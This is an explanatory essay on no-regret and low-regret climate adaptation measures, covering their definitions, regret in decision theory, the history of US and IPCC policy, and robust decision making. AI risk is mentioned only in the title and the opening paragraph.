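# No-regret adaptation measures in climate policy and lessons for AI risk strategy

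## What makes a measure no-regret or low-regret?

A no-regret measure is a precaution that is worth its cost whatever happens, even if the feared danger never comes. A low-regret measure may cause a small loss in some futures but brings large gains in others. Both terms are used in climate policy, where governments have to decide now how to prepare for floods, droughts and heatwaves that may or may not grow worse over decades. The same reasoning applies to other dangers whose size experts dispute, including the risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

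A flood warning system is one of the clearest examples of a no-regret or low-regret measure. A forecasting office uses river gauges and rainfall forecasts to issue warnings, and people move themselves, their animals and their machinery to higher ground. Even a good forecast prevents no damage unless someone passes it on in time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for 195 member governments, counts institutions as well as instruments as parts of such a system in *Annex I*, the glossary to its latest synthesis report.

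The *Early VfM Adaptation Toolkit* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), which advised Britain's aid ministry on what to fund first, reports that monsoon floods and other water-induced disasters already cost Nepal the equivalent of about 1.5% of GDP in an average year and about 5% in exceptional years ("VfM" is "value for money"). A measure that prevents even a modest share of these losses could pay for itself even if the climate did not change, and its benefits would grow if monsoon floods became more severe.

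Warning people of floods is a form of adaptation, which the IPCC's *Annex II* (2022) defines as adjustment to the actual or expected climate and its effects, so as to reduce harm or exploit opportunities. Mitigation, the other half of climate policy, means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Societies need both because greenhouse gases persist and the oceans warm slowly, so the climate will still change somewhat even if mitigation succeeds. The UK Climate Impacts Programme, which advised British organisations on adaptation, makes this point in *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) and recommends starting with the weather that already does damage. Planners use the term "adaptation deficit" for the gap between how well a society copes with its existing climate and how well it could.

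What lies beyond the existing climate is often a matter of deep uncertainty. The IPCC's definition, as *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) quotes it, has three parts, and any one of them is enough. Experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on:

1. which conceptual model describes how the main forces in a system interact;
2. which probability distributions to use for the main variables and parameters;
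3. how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

An engineer planning a dam in Ghana faces conflicting climate projections and has no reliable way to assign them odds. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) compares two climate models for the last two decades of this century. One projects 20% more rain for Ghana than in the late twentieth century, and the other projects 30% less. The paper argues that the engineer can't get the odds by counting how many models fall on each side, because all the models rest on the same incomplete knowledge and may share the same error. People can also disagree about values even with a perfect forecast, as when a town knows exactly how often its river will rise but disagrees about which bank to protect.

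### The test, written out

Write NB(a, s) for the net benefit of a measure *a* in a future *s*: everything the measure gains for society in that future, less everything it costs, compared with doing nothing. The measure is no-regret if

NB(a, s) ≥ 0 for every future *s* under consideration,

and the list of futures must include "no further change". The published definitions agree with this in substance. The IPCC's wording, which Watkiss and colleagues reproduce, requires net social or economic benefits whether or not human-caused climate change occurs. UKCIP asks that a measure be worthwhile "whatever the extent of future climate change", and adds that such measures are at least cost-neutral overall, which is where the "or equal" in the formula comes from. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, adds a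 further condition, that the action involve no hard trade-offs with other policy objectives.

That condition is redundant in principle, because a full account of net benefit already subtracts the harm a measure does to other aims, but accounts are seldom complete in practice. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its 2001 assessment of mitigation, notes that most costing studies of emissions measures left out some of the external costs and some of the costs of implementation. A measure can therefore appear to qualify only because a study omitted a cost such as staffing.

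The test requires no probabilities, which is its great attraction under deep uncertainty. It does not resolve disagreements about models or values. Somebody still has to pick a model to calculate the net benefit in each future, and decide what a life or a wetland is worth in the same units as concrete. For the same measure, one party may calculate a net benefit and another, with different values, a net loss. Planners can run the test under every model and every set of values in dispute. Fewer measures will pass, but those that do will have a very strong claim.

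Planners often test a measure against only one future, in which today's climate continues. Hallegatte and colleagues reason this way about sea walls. In many coastal cities, today's storm surges would justify a wall, and a higher sea would only make it more valuable. This shortcut works when climate change can only increase a measure's benefit. But a dam in Ghana that is profitable under today's rainfall may lose money if the 30% fall occurs. Today's climate is therefore not the worst case for the dam, so it has to pass the test at both ends of the rainfall range.

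For a low-regret measure the inequality is looser:

NB(a, s) ≥ −ε for every future *s*, with a large gain in at least some of them,

where ε is a loss the planner can bear without much pain. Drainage is the usual illustration. UKCIP cites a rule of Britain's Highways Agency that storm-water calculations should allow for rainfall 20% more intense than the standard design figure. Somewhat wider pipes add little to the bill while the trench is open, and if the heavier rain never comes the agency has wasted a small sum. *Degrees of Change*, a Canadian report on the stakes of a warming climate, rests the label on the same thought: the cost is so low that nobody much minds having paid it for nothing. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) lists such "safety margins" separately from no-regret strategies, which is probably the clearer practice, since it names what the money buys.

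Nothing in the definition fixes the size of ε, and a loss that a ministry would hardly notice could ruin a village. Usage is looser still. Watkiss and colleagues find no agreed definition of low-regret, and they collect four meanings from the literature:

- a measure that is no-regret by nature but carries opportunity, policy or transaction costs;
- a measure that is probably worth doing already, often with benefits that resist pricing, such as better climate data;
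- a cheap measure that pays off handsomely if the climate changes, or that does well in most futures though not all;
- a measure that is robust (it performs acceptably across many futures) or flexible (planners can alter it later).

Only a cheap measure has a clear limit on how much it can lose. A measure that does well in most futures may still fail disastrously in another, so when a plan calls a measure "low-regret", readers should ask how much it could lose in the worst case.

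Even careful guides classify similar measures differently. UKCIP lists "avoid building on flood plains when relocating" as no-regret and "restrict development in flood-prone areas" as low-regret, while Hallegatte and colleagues cite limits on building in flood-prone areas as an example of no-regret. Opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up, may explain the difference. A firm that is already moving gives up little by choosing higher ground, but a council that forbids building gives up the homes, rents and taxes that the land would have yielded. Whether the ban counts as no-regret depends on how highly one values them.

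### Win-win measures and co-benefits

Policy documents often run "no-regret" and "win-win" together. A win-win measure reduces climate risk and also serves some other social, environmental or economic aim. The extra gain is a co-benefit, which the IPCC defines as a positive effect that a measure aimed at one objective has on another. (The opposite is an adverse side-effect.) So "win-win" counts the aims that a measure serves, whereas "no-regret" concerns the sign of the total in each future. It helps to split the total up:

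NB(a, s) = D(a, s) + B(a) − C(a)

Here D is the weather damage that the measure prevents in future *s*, B is its co-benefits minus its side effects, and C is its cost. For simplicity, we assume B and C are the same in every future.

A green roof cools the building, slows rainwater runoff and saves energy, and UKCIP lists it as win-win. It still fails the no-regret test if it costs more than those benefits are worth in an unchanged climate. A warning system can pass with no co-benefits at all, because D is already large under today's floods. Repairing leaks in water mains can pass on B alone, because the water saved every year, even without a drought, may cover the cost. Many measures that pass because of B are hardly climate measures. Watkiss and colleagues give the example of reducing crop losses after harvest, and note that many such options are really development options. A government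 may have excellent reasons to fund them, but a long list of them does not show that it has prepared for a changed climate.

### Regret in decision theory

Decision theorists use "regret" for something else, and the two senses can recommend opposite choices. In decision theory, the regret of an option in a given future is the gap between what the option yields there and what the best available option would have yielded there:

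R(a, s) = max over *b* of NB(b, s) − NB(a, s)

The climate test compares a measure with doing nothing, while regret is measured against the best available option. A measure has zero regret in every future only if no alternative beats it in any of them, which is a much harder standard to meet than a net benefit of at least zero.

Under the minimax regret rule, a planner finds each option's largest regret across all the futures and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. Like the no-regret test, the rule needs no probabilities. Suppose a coastal town can pay for a flood warning system or a sea wall, but not both. The numbers are invented, in millions of any currency, with the regret in brackets.

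| Option | No further change | Moderate change | Severe change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system | +10 (0) | +15 (5) | +20 (100) | 100 |
| Sea wall | −40 (50) | +20 (0) | +120 (0) | 50 |
| Nothing | 0 (10) | 0 (20) | 0 (120) | 120 |

The warning system passes the no-regret test because it gains in every column, while the wall fails because it loses 40 if the climate stays as it is. Yet the wall is the better choice under minimax regret. If severe change comes, a town with only the warning system gets 20 instead of the 120 it could have had. That shortfall of 100 is twice the largest shortfall the wall could cause, so the town could regret its "no-regret" choice, in the ordinary sense of the word, more than it could regret the wall.

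Expected value also favors the wall if severe change is likely enough. Suppose only the two extreme futures are possible, and let *p* be the probability of severe change. The warning system is then worth 10(1 − p) + 20p, or 10 + 10p, on average, and the wall is worth −40(1 − p) + 120p, or −40 + 160p. The wall is worth more when 150p exceeds 50, which means when *p* is above one in three. The town only needs to know whether *p* is above that threshold, though deep uncertainty may prevent a precise estimate. Advisers who put the chance at 50% and at 90% would both build the wall, while advisers at 25% and 40% would choose differently even though their estimates are closer.

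A weakness of minimax regret is that its choice can depend on a single future in the table. Without severe change, the warning system's largest regret drops to 5 against the wall's 50, so the rule favours the warning system instead of the wall. The same switch happens if severe change stays in the table but the wall would gain less than 70 there. Whoever decides which extreme futures to include therefore largely decides what the town builds, and the rule gives no guidance about how far-fetched a future may be. The warning system's no-regret label is more stable. Removing a future or finding a better project wouldn't change it, though adding a future in which the system loses money would.

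The no-regret test and minimax regret sometimes agree. Hallegatte and colleagues compare three plans for a forested river basin, scoring each with plus and minus signs under four combinations of climate and timber demand. The plan with one medium-sized dam does best if the future resembles the past, but does harm if heavier rain coincides with more logging. The other two plans, which combine smaller dams with some forest management, score positive in all four futures. The no-regret test rejects the medium-sized dam but can't choose between the other two plans, because it doesn't rank the measures that pass. Minimax regret also rejects the medium-sized dam if each sign is treated as one point, which Hallegatte and colleagues do not do. It then favors the plan with a pair of smaller dams, which is never more than one point short of the best plan.

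In 2001 the IPCC mentioned a broader definition, close to the decision theorist's idea, under which a no-regrets policy would also not turn out, in hindsight, to have ruled out even better outcomes, for instance by locking a country into one technology. It added that the literature on mitigation had not adopted this definition. The narrower meaning persisted, and it leaves out this opportunity cost.

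### What else the money could do, and how high to build

The town has this problem only because it must choose between the projects. Suppose it can afford both and their benefits simply add up (in reality a wall leaves fewer floods to warn people of). Together they yield −30, +35 and +140. That is better than the wall alone in every future, by exactly the value of the warning system, so the town should install the warning system whether or not it builds the wall. The wall then has to be better than no wall, rather than better than the warning system, and its threshold in the comparison of the two extreme futures falls from one in three to one in four.

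A no-regret measure competes with a bolder one only where doing the first rules out the second. Usually this happens because there isn't enough money for both. Staff time and political attention can also be limited. A town with one flood engineer, or a council that will hold only one long debate on flooding in a decade, has to choose even if it has enough money. A measure can also make its alternatives harder to carry out. *Degrees of Change* warns that once a coastal defence is built, governments have little incentive to discourage building along the seafront, and every new house there makes a later retreat from the shore more expensive. The no-regret label doesn't account for these conflicts. It means that a measure is better than doing nothing, but a planner with a fixed budget also needs to know what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

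Some of the conflict comes from treating the wall as a single object instead of assessing each metre of height separately. The first metre stops the frequent floods, while the third adds protection only against rare ones. Here is the same hypothetical wall, broken down by metre.

| Part of the wall | No further change | Moderate change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First metre | +5 | +15 | +40 |
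| Second metre | −5 | +15 | +45 |
| Third metre | −40 | −10 | +35 |
| Whole wall | −40 | +20 | +120 |

The first metre is no-regret. The second risks 5 for a possible gain of 45, which most people would call low-regret. The third is a bet on severe change. A sea wall on the same coast can therefore be no-regret or high-regret depending on its height, so a planner who uses the label ought to state the height. Watkiss and colleagues report that some studies rate as high-regret measures that others rate as low-regret, most often engineered structures. They trace this disagreement to whether a study took future climate change and its uncertainty into account, so the label depends on the study's framing as well as the project's size.

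Assessing a project's parts together can also hide a weak one. A two-metre wall, assessed as a whole, yields 0, +30 and +85 and passes the no-regret test, although its upper metre would fail alone. Anyone who wants a doubtful component approved can therefore attach it to a good one. Testing each increment separately, wherever the project can be divided, prevents this.

The cost of a real wall divides less neatly by height, because much of it may lie in the foundations. But the town's dilemma is smaller if it can choose the height. If the town adds the one-metre and two-metre walls to its original options, and can still fund only one project, the minimax-regret choice becomes the two-metre wall instead of the full wall. The two-metre wall has a largest regret of 35 and loses nothing if the climate stays as it is.

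## How did the idea pass from emissions policy into adaptation planning?

The phrase "no regrets" first mattered in climate policy in a debate about emissions. Around 1990 governments were negotiating a climate treaty, and some wanted to promise only those cuts that would pay for themselves through cheaper energy or cleaner air. The IPCC's 2007 mitigation report still used the term in that sense. But the IPCC's first assessment had already applied the same reasoning to adaptation, covering coasts, farms and emergency planning as well as power stations. It took most of two decades for adaptation measures to be called "no regrets" too.

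### The IPCC's first list

Three working groups wrote the first assessment, covering the science, the impacts and the possible responses. The United States chaired the group on responses, which had little firm knowledge to work with. The scientists expected temperatures to rise by about 0.3°C per decade if governments did little, but nobody could yet say how the change would differ by region, how well any response would work or what it would cost.

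The group published its conclusions in 1990 in the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary of the Response Strategies Working Group*. It judged the possible harm serious enough for governments to start with strategies that "can be justified immediately even in the face of significant uncertainties". It preferred measures that were worth having for reasons other than climate change and could be altered as governments learned more. Its short-term list for emissions began with energy efficiency, which would help the economy, reduce other pollution and make energy supplies more secure. The short-term list for adaptation came directly below and began with preparing for emergencies and disasters.

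The group's advice on coasts comes close to what a planner would now call no-regret. It urged countries to improve evacuation plans, identify the areas most at risk and stop new development from making them more vulnerable. It considered these steps "beneficial in their own right". Although it saw no impending catastrophe, it wanted them taken soon because delay would close off opportunities. They were also cheap compared with building defences. The group estimated that defending the world's developed coasts against a one-metre rise in sea level would take about 360,000 kilometres of barriers and $500 billion over a century. Helping developing countries draw up coastal plans would cost $10 million over five years.

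The group recommended that anyone designing coastal infrastructure allow for a higher sea, though it did not think the threat yet warranted new sea walls. Its reason was that allowing for the rise at the start is sometimes cheaper than rebuilding later. The same reasoning applies to the Highways Agency's wider drains.

On farming and water, the group favoured better food storage, more efficient production of milk and meat, and better water management. It thought such measures were "probably economically justified under present-day conditions", and worth taking even if the climate never changed. It put large dams in a separate list of options that were costly or better left until scientists knew more about the impacts. That list also included removing subsidies for the wasteful use of resources. This seems odd, because the group elsewhere described removing harmful farm subsidies as good for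 the economy. The IPCC's next assessment suggests that governments find such subsidies hard to remove because they often keep them to protect particular groups of people, who can lose from a measure even when it benefits society as a whole.

The group's estimates for coasts covered only costs. The IPCC acknowledged that nobody had yet assessed the costs and benefits of the options in detail, so "justified" could only mean that the case looked plausible. Even so, when the energy subgroup recommended taking steps "now" to limit emissions, delegates objected that the word was too urgent. A footnote records their concern that countries could act only as fast as their knowledge and circumstances allowed.

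### The Bush administration's policy

The same reasoning became the basis of a US negotiating position. Hecht and Tirpak, who worked on climate policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency, recount the treaty's history in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*. They quote Secretary of State James Baker, who told the response group's first meeting in early 1989 that governments should focus on "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change". His examples were energy efficiency, reforestation and cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer.

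President George H. W. Bush took the same line when he addressed the IPCC in February 1990, speaking of "steps that make sense on their own merits" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The steps included a revised Clean Air Act, more efficient energy technology and a plan to plant a billion trees a year. The approach had its name by the following year, when White House counsel Boyden Gray and his co-author Rivkin presented the administration's international proposals in *Foreign Policy* under the title *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991).

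According to Hecht and Tirpak, the American position combined "no regrets" with two other principles. A treaty should cover all greenhouse gases, along with the forests and other sinks that absorb them, and action should be voluntary, with no binding targets or dates. European governments wanted binding targets and dates. In November 1990, The Christian Science Monitor's *Too Cool on Warming* described the United States as "increasingly odd man out", noting that Japan had just adopted a goal of holding its emissions at 1990 levels by 2000 and that Germany thought a 25% cut by 2005 feasible.

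There is a good case that the policy was a sensible way to begin. Estimates of the cost of cutting emissions varied widely. The President's economic advisers estimated that moving to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. A year later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued that the country could reduce carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost. A government that didn't know which estimate to believe could still defend measures that made sense under either. *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett 2008), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, compares the administration's plan with the IPCC's own criteria and shows that the two matched.

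The other reading is that "no regrets" set a ceiling, and the administration would do only what was worth doing anyway. An episode from April 1992 supports this. Government analysts had recalculated what existing programmes would achieve and found that American emissions in 2000 would be within 1.5% to 6% of their 1990 level. Environmentalists and other governments assumed that the United States could now accept a target, since it was so close to meeting one, but senior White House officials still refused.

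The officials feared that if the government promised a level of emissions, it might have to find further and costlier measures if the population or the economy grew faster than forecast, or if fuel prices fell. Their concern had some force, since a government that promises a list of measures knows roughly what it has agreed to do. But their argument also confirms the reading of no-regret measures as a ceiling, because only a binding target could have obliged the government to go beyond measures that paid for themselves. The treaty that 154 governments signed in Rio de Janeiro that June asked rich countries to aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 but did not bind them to do it.

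Hecht and Tirpak are fairly sympathetic to the American doubts about Europe. They suggest that many European governments valued targets as a show of leadership, and they note that by 1995 the European Community had still not agreed on the carbon tax meant to deliver its emissions cuts. Japan and Canada also expected to miss their goals. This is evidence that the targets were harder to meet than their supporters had claimed, but it doesn't show that measures that paid for themselves were enough.

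The policy led to modest action at home. Parker and Blodgett report that the administration's national plan of December 1992 consisted mainly of an inventory of emissions and a description of what the government was already doing. Voluntary schemes formed its core, led by the Environmental Protection Agency's "Green Lights" programme. The plan also relied on a new energy law, which Congress had written largely in response to Iraq's seizure of Kuwait's oil and in which lower emissions were often a side benefit. The White House did not need to ask Congress for new regulatory powers for any of this, which was politically convenient and helps to explain why the approach outlasted the Bush presidency.

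If a government treats the no-regret test for emissions as a ceiling, and adopts only the measures that pass it, its list of measures will stay the same however bad the news about the climate. Suppose a new boiler costs a factory 10 more than the old model and saves it 8 in fuel, while the damage it prevents by slowing climate change is worth 5. The boiler is worth buying for society, because the total benefit of 13 is more than 10. But it fails the test, which excludes the 5. If scientists discover that climate change will do ten times as much harm, the boiler will prevent damage worth 50 but still fail, because the fuel savings are still 8. The list can grow only for unrelated reasons, such as a rise in the price of oil. A government that uses the test as a starting point avoids this problem, because it can add the boiler later for other reasons.

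President Clinton changed the goal more than the method. In 1993 he committed the country to returning to 1990 emissions by 2000, and his administration published a plan with 50 measures, some regulatory. Parker and Blodgett call his plans "industrial strength 'no regrets'" because they still assumed that the country could reach a modest target at little or no cost. The United States and other nations then failed to meet the treaty's goals, which led to negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol and its mandatory limits. The measures were too small in total to meet the goal, even though each may well have paid for itself.

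People who wanted a very different policy also used the slogan. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (Adler, Crews and colleagues, 2000) offered a self-described free-market approach to the "uncertain risks" of climate change. It was published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much environmental regulation.

### "Beyond no regrets"

The IPCC rejected the ceiling in its second assessment, in 1995, without naming any government. Its *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change found significant no-regret opportunities in most countries, then gave "rationales for action beyond no regrets". The simplest is that climate change would probably do net harm, so preventing some of it has a value that the no-regret test leaves out (the missing 5 in the boiler example). Another is that people are risk-averse and reasonably pay more than the average loss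 to avoid a small chance of a very large one, as when they insure a house. The IPCC also cited the precautionary principle, which the 1992 treaty had adopted. Under this principle, governments should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage because full scientific certainty is lacking.

The same document defines no-regret measures as those whose benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, "excluding the benefits of climate change mitigation". The IPCC also called them "measures worth doing anyway".

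The IPCC also reported that experts, despite their other differences, agreed that energy efficiency could improve by perhaps 10% to 30% beyond existing trends over the next two to three decades, at no net cost or at a profit. Energy use was otherwise going to grow, so emissions could keep rising even with these savings. If a country's energy use were on course to rise by 40%, for example, and efficiency measures cut the projected total by a fifth, the country would still use 12% more energy than at the start.

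The cost of going beyond the free savings was in dispute. Most of the economy-wide studies that the IPCC reviewed put the annual effect of holding rich countries' emissions at 1990 levels between a gain of 0.5% of GDP and a loss of 2%, or between a gain of about $60 billion and a loss of about $240 billion for those countries together. Ending fuel subsidies looked like a better bargain, because studies suggested it could reduce global emissions by 4% to 18% and also raise incomes.

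The 1995 assessment also treated no-regret measures as part of a larger plan. The money they save can pay for some of the measures that do cost something, and the emissions they avoid give governments more time to learn how serious the danger is and to bring in new technology. The IPCC described the task as choosing a prudent strategy and adjusting it as knowledge improved, rather than finding the best policy for the next hundred years. These benefits make a stronger case for starting with no-regret measures than their low cost alone, but only if governments set the savings aside for measures that cost money and use the time to decide on further ones.

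In the same document, the IPCC also made the no-regret argument for adaptation, but without using the term. It said that some adaptation options would help societies cope with existing climate variability.

### Can a measure really cost less than nothing?

The IPCC's work on mitigation tied the term still more closely to emissions in the next two assessments. In 2001 the IPCC defined no-regret options as ways of reducing greenhouse gas emissions that have negative net costs. *Market efficiency* (2007), a section of the IPCC's report on mitigation, again used the term for emissions cuts with a negative cost. By convention, both left any benefit from a more stable climate out of the cost.

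The definition invited the objection that if a measure saved more than it cost, someone would already have taken it. The IPCC explained the dispute with a graph that plots a country's economic output against how far it has reduced its emissions. A curve marks the most output the country could have at each level of reduction, given its technology and resources. An economy on the curve wastes nothing, so any further cut in emissions must reduce output. No-regret measures exist only if the economy lies below the curve, where it could have lower emissions and higher output at the same time.

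Economists who modelled the whole economy usually assumed that it began on the curve, so in their models every emissions cut had a positive cost. Engineers who examined boilers, motors and light bulbs one at a time found plenty of equipment that was worse than the best available, so they assumed that the economy began below the curve. A model that starts from an efficient economy can't be evidence against free savings, because that assumption rules them out. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits*, part of the 2001 assessment, makes a similar point about models that search for the cheapest energy system. Because these models implicitly start from the best possible arrangement, they "provide no information about the negative cost potentials".

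The engineers' method was also flawed, because it largely ignored how measures affect one another. Insulation, for instance, saves less money in a house that already has an efficient boiler. Studies that considered all the measures together found higher total costs.

By 2001 the IPCC reported agreement that some no-regret potential existed. Part of it came from market failures, such as buyers not knowing how much electricity a refrigerator will use, and part came from side benefits such as cleaner air. The rest came from what economists call a double dividend, in which a government taxes carbon and uses the revenue to cut other taxes that discourage work or investment. In 2007 the IPCC recorded the objection that if those other taxes are harmful, the government ought to cut them anyway, so the gain should not be counted as a benefit of climate policy. Similarly, when an official claims that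 a climate measure is free because it comes with any other reform, one can ask whether the reform needed the climate measure.

Agreement that free savings existed did not mean that governments could obtain them. Someone had to design a policy that corrected the market failure for less than the failure was costing, and a government had to adopt it. The mitigation literature treated this as the key question and left it open. Evaluations of actual programmes are needed to show whether the savings were achieved.

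### From fuel bills to floods

Planners hardly needed to change the test when they applied it to adaptation, but the source of the benefit changed. If the climate changes no further, cutting emissions prevents no climate damage, so the co-benefits must cover the whole cost. The argument over emissions was therefore always about fuel bills, air pollution and taxes. A flood warning system can cover its cost through its intended benefit, reducing flood damage, even if the climate changes no further.

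This also makes the label more useful in adaptation. A list of no-regret emissions cuts stays the same however dangerous the climate turns out to be, as the boiler example showed. But a planner who assesses flood warnings has to study floods, and so learns something about the danger even while testing the measure against today's weather. Adaptation also has less of a free-rider problem, because the benefit of protecting a town's streets goes largely to the people who pay for it. The climate benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes mostly to other countries, so it may prefer to wait for them to act first.

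The economists' objection also applies to adaptation, though less strongly. If flood warnings already pay for themselves, every flood-prone valley should have them. One explanation for why some don't is that warnings are hard to sell. A warning helps everyone who hears it, including people who did not pay, so the market will provide too few and a public body has to step in. Economists who disagreed about whether factories overlook profitable boilers could more easily accept that markets undersupply warnings.

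Adaptation planners were using the label in this sense by 2007. That year, UKCIP's guide to adaptation options gave examples of no-regret measures, while the IPCC's report on mitigation still used the term only for emissions cuts. Soon afterwards, *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* listed no-regret strategies among the ways to plan for a climate that nobody could forecast in detail. In 2012, Hallegatte and colleagues used the approach in a World Bank working paper on investment.

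### "No" becomes "low"

The IPCC gave the idea a prominent place in adaptation in 2012 with its special report *Managing the Risks of Extreme Events and Disasters to Advance Climate Change Adaptation*. The summary for policymakers used "low-regrets" instead of the earlier "no-regret" for measures that bring benefits in the current climate and across a range of future climates.

A table in that summary shows what its authors had in mind. For heat waves in European cities, the low-regret options include:

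- warning systems that reach elderly people and others at particular risk;
- maps of where vulnerable people are, with measures to match;
- public advice on what to do in extreme heat;
- the use of social care networks to contact those who may need help.

For hurricanes in the United States and the Caribbean, the options are stricter building codes and their enforcement, better forecasts and warnings linked to evacuation plans, and regional risk pooling, in which several countries share the cost of insuring against disasters. Most of the measures on both lists would have been familiar to the working group that recommended disaster preparedness and better evacuation planning in 1990.

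The table is most helpful in showing what the low-regret options leave out. Scientists were confident that European heat waves would become more frequent and severe, so the table adds measures that depend on this trend, such as more green space in cities and changes to how public buildings stay cool. They knew much less about how hurricanes would change in any one region, so the table adds advice to stay flexible and learn from experience. The low-regret options come first in both cases, but planners can go further with heat because they know more about the hazard.

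There was good reason to soften "no" to "low", because very few protective measures bring a net benefit whatever the weather. An efficient boiler saves fuel every winter, and its owner can check the saving against a bill. A heat warning system costs money every year but saves lives only when a heat wave comes, so it could lose money over a run of cool summers, even in a climate where it is well worth having on average. The softer word also allows planners to include an allowance for future change, such as the extra width of a drain, which the strict test would reject.

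The wider term, "low-regret", was somewhat less rigorous. The 1995 definition of "no-regret" requires a measure's benefits to cover its costs independently of climate policy, and a sceptic can check whether they do, whereas "low" has no fixed threshold. This made it easier to agree on a list of measures, partly because each one had to meet a weaker standard.

The IPCC's adaptation reports clearly treated low-regret measures as a minimum, a point that had divided governments twenty years earlier. The 2012 report described the measures as "starting points". The 2014 report called reducing vulnerability to the present climate "a first step", and set low-regret measures beside larger adjustments, including the transformation of whole systems. A city can set up a warning system while it is still deciding whether to rebuild its harbour, but the system does not help it decide how high the new quay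 should be. The 2022 report included a box on such decisions under deep uncertainty. It covered methods such as robust decision making, which tests a plan against many possible futures, and adaptation pathways, which delay later steps until there are signs that they are needed.

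## How do planners choose measures that hold up across many climate futures?

Engineers have usually forecast the conditions a project will face and then designed the best project for them. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* calls this "predict-then-act". This approach works well when the forecast is good, but long-range forecasts often aren't. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of 1970s scenarios of US energy use by 2000. The forecasters extended past relationships, most of which stopped holding after the 1973 oil shock led to large gains in energy efficiency.

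Ho Chi Minh City, in Vietnam, based its flood defences on the best predictions its planners had of the climate and urban growth. Over about fifteen years the city planned, and began to build, works costing billions of dollars, including 6,000 kilometres of canals and pipes and roughly 170 kilometres of dikes and river barriers. By 2012 rainfall and tides had already exceeded the predictions. People had also settled in areas where nobody had projected growth, perhaps because the new works made the land seem safe. The city's flood committee worried that the defences might now make flooding worse in some districts. That would be maladaptation, in which a measure meant to reduce climate harm increases it.

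A process that needs a single forecast also gives experts a reason to sound surer than they are, and their opponents a reason to attack the forecast instead of the plan. Hallegatte and colleagues use a rough calculation for New Orleans to show how far apart the two sides can end up. They assume that protecting the city against the strongest hurricanes would cost $20 billion. With first-guess figures, the benefit is well below that, at $1.3 billion or $6 billion depending on how heavily the analyst discounts future losses. But climate change and sinking land could make such floods five times as frequent, and insurers' figures leave out much of the damage. Across the assumptions that the paper treats as reasonable, the benefit ranges from $0.6 billion to more than $140 billion. Part of that range comes from value judgments that better forecasts could not settle, such as how much extra weight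 to give losses that fall on the poor.

Averaging the forecasts doesn't help. About half of the climate models project more rain over India and half project less. A planner who relies on the average would expect no change and be unprepared for either outcome.

### Five ways to depend less on a forecast

Architects in Paris face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, Hallegatte points out that a building for Cordoba's climate, in southern Spain, is no harder or more expensive to design than one for Paris. But Paris may eventually have a climate like Cordoba's or only one like Bordeaux's, and it is much less obvious how to design a building that copes with both.

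*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* suggests that infrastructure designers stop optimising for one projected climate. They could instead use the methods organisations apply to exchange rates or research projects, where nobody expects a reliable forecast. The paper examines five approaches: no-regret measures, reversible choices, safety margins, "soft" measures and shorter-lived investments.

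Planners can justify no-regret measures without a climate forecast, because the benefits already cover the costs. According to Hallegatte, adaptation in Mumbai could reduce direct losses from a once-in-a-century flood to below their present level, and many of the available options are no-regret.

Reversible choices limit the losses from being wrong. A council that refuses permission to build on land that might flood gives up some profitable development, but it can allow building very quickly if the land turns out to be safe. If it allows building and the land turns out to be dangerous, it has to defend the houses or move the people, both of which are difficult and expensive.

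Where planners can't reverse a choice, they may be able to add a cheap safety margin. Water managers in Copenhagen design drains for 70% more runoff than the city has now, to allow for population growth and heavier rain. The 70% is a rough figure, but it is large enough for almost any change that climate models project this century. The extra capacity costs little at the design stage, as with the Highways Agency's wider pipes.

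"Soft" measures are financial or institutional, such as early warnings, evacuation plans and insurance, while "hard" measures are structures such as sea walls and dikes. A city can revise its warnings or insurance terms every year as it learns more about the risk. Shorter-lived investments also help because uncertainty about the climate grows with time. Some foresters have switched to species they can harvest sooner, and a town with land that could begin to flood might prefer to put cheap houses there instead of ones built to last a century.

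The approaches overlap, since a flood warning is soft, easy to change and often no-regret. Most also have drawbacks. Cheap houses, for example, need replacing. Hallegatte and colleagues think the measures least suited to deep uncertainty are those that planners can neither reverse nor give a cheap safety margin, such as retreat from the coast. Retreat may be more suitable than they suggest in places where the only doubt is how soon the sea will arrive.

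Planners still have to test the whole plan to find out how large a margin to buy and whether several such measures together will be enough.

### Robust decision making, step by step

One method for choosing such measures is robust decision making (RDM), developed by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. In its five steps, planners frame the decision, evaluate a strategy across many futures, analyse where it is vulnerable, weigh trade-offs, and devise new strategies and futures to test. A hypothetical city's thirty-year water plan can show how the steps fit together.

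The city's water department first meets with farmers, residents and environmental groups to agree on goals, options and what they don't know. Suppose they want to ration water in no more than one year in twenty, but are unsure about future rainfall and population growth. They only need to agree on a range for each that includes everyone's view, not on the most likely value.

Analysts then run the existing plan through a computer model of the water system, say a thousand times, using a different combination of rainfall and population to represent each possible future. The runs show in which futures the plan meets the goal and in which it fails. Analysts don't need to estimate how probable any future is at this stage.

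Suppose the plan fails in 200 of the thousand futures. It is hard to learn much from a list of 200 failures, so the analysts use a technique called scenario discovery. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. It might find that the plan usually fails when rainfall drops by more than 10% and the population grows by more than 20%. Two numbers measure how good a description this is:

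- coverage, the share of all failures that occur under these conditions;
- density, the share of futures under these conditions in which the plan fails.

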